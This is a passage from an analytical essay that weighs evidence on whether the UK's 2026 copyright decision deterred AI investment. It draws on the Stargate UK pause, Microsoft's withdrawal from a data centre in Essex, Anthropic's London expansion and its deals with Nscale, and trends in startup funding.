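The industry's best evidence came three weeks after the March decision, when OpenAI paused Stargate UK. The company had announced the project in September 2025, with plans to rent up to 8,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale at several British sites, and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI said on 9 April that it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026).

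That statement doesn't mention copyright, but OpenAI had also spoken to the news site Politico, and copyright was among the reasons it gave there. Reports differ on how much it mattered. *High energy costs and regulations* (Knobloch) describes predictable rules on issues such as copyright as one of several factors in OpenAI's investment decisions, while Verdict calls them "central".

It is an odd reason for this project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said the chips would let its models run on local computers for public services, banks and similar customers, and OpenAI can do that without copying any training data in Britain. The law also hadn't changed between September and April. A looser law had become less likely, which would matter if OpenAI had hoped to train models at these sites later, but it doesn't seem to have said so.

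OpenAI had other reasons to hesitate. Bloomberg linked the pause to an effort to control spending before a stock-market listing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable" when the rest of Europe had similar copyright issues, and pointed to energy costs and wider economic risks. The plans may never have been very firm. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). OpenAI had also lobbied for option 2, so it had an interest in letting ministers think they had lost a data centre because of copyright.

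OpenAI kept its staff in Britain. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* quotes the company's spokesperson as saying that London was "home to our largest international research hub". Less than a month later, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) announced that OpenAI had leased 88,500 square feet in King's Cross, partly for research and engineering teams. This suggests that the copyright rules have not driven the researchers away, though it doesn't contradict techUK's warning about training.

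### A missing grid connection in Essex

In October Microsoft withdrew from a £2 billion data centre that Nscale was planning in Loughton, Essex, billed as the largest in Britain. *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that delays in connecting the site to the electricity grid had threatened its 2027 opening. Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). The reports attribute the withdrawal to the power supply, not copyright. Microsoft had asked Parliament for a copyright exception, so it would have had good reason to mention copyright if that had influenced its decision.

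Meanwhile, Nscale's American business was growing fast. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that Anthropic agreed in August to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing power in West Virginia. Koopman (2026) reported in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* that, the day after news of Microsoft's withdrawal, the two companies were in talks about a second deal of about the same size at the same campus.

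Of the events of 2026, this looks the most like what techUK predicted, because a British company is meeting an American developer's demand for computers from a site in America. If Anthropic plans to train models there, fair use may be part of the attraction. Neither company seems to have said so, and electricity is a more obvious explanation. The West Virginia plans include a power plant on the site, while Loughton has to wait for power from the grid. Microsoft had also signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia site in March but dropped it over the summer, so it withdrew from plans with Nscale both in the US, which has fair use, and in the UK, which does not.

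### Anthropic's 800 desks

In the spring, the government tried to persuade Anthropic, which had fallen out with the US Defense Department, to expand in the UK. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) said the proposals ranged from a bigger London office to a dual stock listing. O'Malley had hoped the UK would get the company's headquarters.

Anthropic took office space in London for 800 people, about four times its staff there. Its regional head, Pip White, said the reasons were ambitious customers, institutions that understand AI safety and "an exceptional pool of AI talent", according to Quinn in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*. She did not mention copyright in the remarks Quinn quotes.

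There is no sign that Anthropic is moving its headquarters. It also chose the Nasdaq exchange in New York for its shares, and appointed an investment platform to offer some of them to people in Britain (Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warned that if American companies can reach British investors this way, they may not bother to list in London as well. That is a problem for the financial regulator, and a copyright exception wouldn't solve it.

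Other American companies expanded too. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). "It's all about talent," said Mike Wiseman of British Land, a property developer with an interest in the boom. The newcomers also compete with British startups for staff, which may be a bigger threat to some founders than investment leaving London.

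### Where are the large models trained?

The evidence is thinnest on investment in training AI models, the kind that matters most. When officials wrote the impact assessment, they knew of no leading model trained in a British data centre. The two big projects of 2026 have not changed this, since one was designed for running models and is on hold, and the other has lost its customer. Developers seldom say where they train their models, so smaller training runs may well have taken place in Britain without outsiders knowing.

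Britain had no large AI training runs before March, so none could have moved abroad afterwards. Copyright may explain their absence, but so may expensive electricity and slow grid connections.

The decision left the law unchanged, so the only companies it could have disappointed were those that had made plans in the hope of reform. Companies don't usually publish such plans.

Two London research labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, may provide a better test. They raised $1.1 billion and $650 million respectively in the spring, their first major funding, so both can presumably afford to train large models and choose where to do it. If they trained abroad and showed that British sites were otherwise competitive, techUK would have a much stronger case. But Dealroom describes Ineffable's work as "post-LLM AI", and it is unclear how much human writing such systems will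 need.

### What the industry asked for in the autumn

In September, senior figures from BT, HPE, Leonardo and other companies signed an open letter asking Andy Burnham's government to spend more than £20 billion on sovereign AI over five years. In the letter, which the British AI lab Cosine coordinated, they called for computing power, data centres, energy and government contracts, as well as support for British models in defence, science and public services (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). They also wanted a capability plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support.

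UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, made a similar appeal to the Chancellor before the October Budget. It warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" dependent on foreign technology (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). The founders of ElevenLabs, Synthesia and other startups asked for changes to the employment rules that can stop staff from joining or starting a competitor (Koopman, 2026, *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*).

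Copyright reform was not among the reported demands. Its absence from the Cosine letter is a little surprising, because training a British model in Britain requires training data. But several of the signatories sell computers, networks or services that such a programme would buy, so it makes sense that they asked for money. techUK and Startup Coalition did not run these campaigns, and both may have kept raising copyright in private. Still, techUK's Antony Walker told the Lords that copyright was as important as energy and computing power. If it were, one would expect more companies to raise it when they ask the government for help.

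### What would have happened otherwise?

Ali and Walker wrote that without the right framework "investment and innovation flows elsewhere". If they meant that total investment in Britain would fall, that has not happened so far for startups. They may also have meant that Britain would attract less investment than it would under a looser copyright law, which could be true even if investment rises.

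Suppose British AI startups raise a record $25 billion in 2026, but would have raised $27 billion with a copyright exception. The law would then have cost them $2 billion, but investment figures would not show the loss because they only count money actually raised. An effect of that size would also be very hard to detect. Isomorphic Labs raised slightly more than $2 billion in a single round, so one company signing in July instead of June could change a half-yearly total by more than the whole effect of the law.

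The lobbyists have the same problem with Stargate UK. To blame copyright for the pause, they would need a reason to think OpenAI would have gone ahead under option 2, even though British electricity would have been just as expensive.

Forecasts partly get around the problem, but the one Europe Economics produced for CCIA did badly. It put British AI investment in 2025 at $6.4 billion with a copyright exception, and less without one. There was no exception, and startups raised about $8 billion, although the two figures may use different definitions of AI investment.

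Dealroom found that venture capital grew faster in Britain than in any of Europe's other nine largest markets, most of which are in the EU and have a copyright exception with an opt-out. If investors cared a great deal about such exceptions, one might have expected faster growth in those countries. But the comparison covers startups of every kind, and much of Britain's growth came from a few very large funding rounds.

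It would be more informative to compare startups that depend on copyrighted work with startups that don't, both in Britain and in a country that has changed its law. If copyright matters as much as the lobbyists say, only the startups that depend on copyrighted work should do noticeably better after the change. This comparison would require knowing what each startup trains on, which most of them don't disclose.
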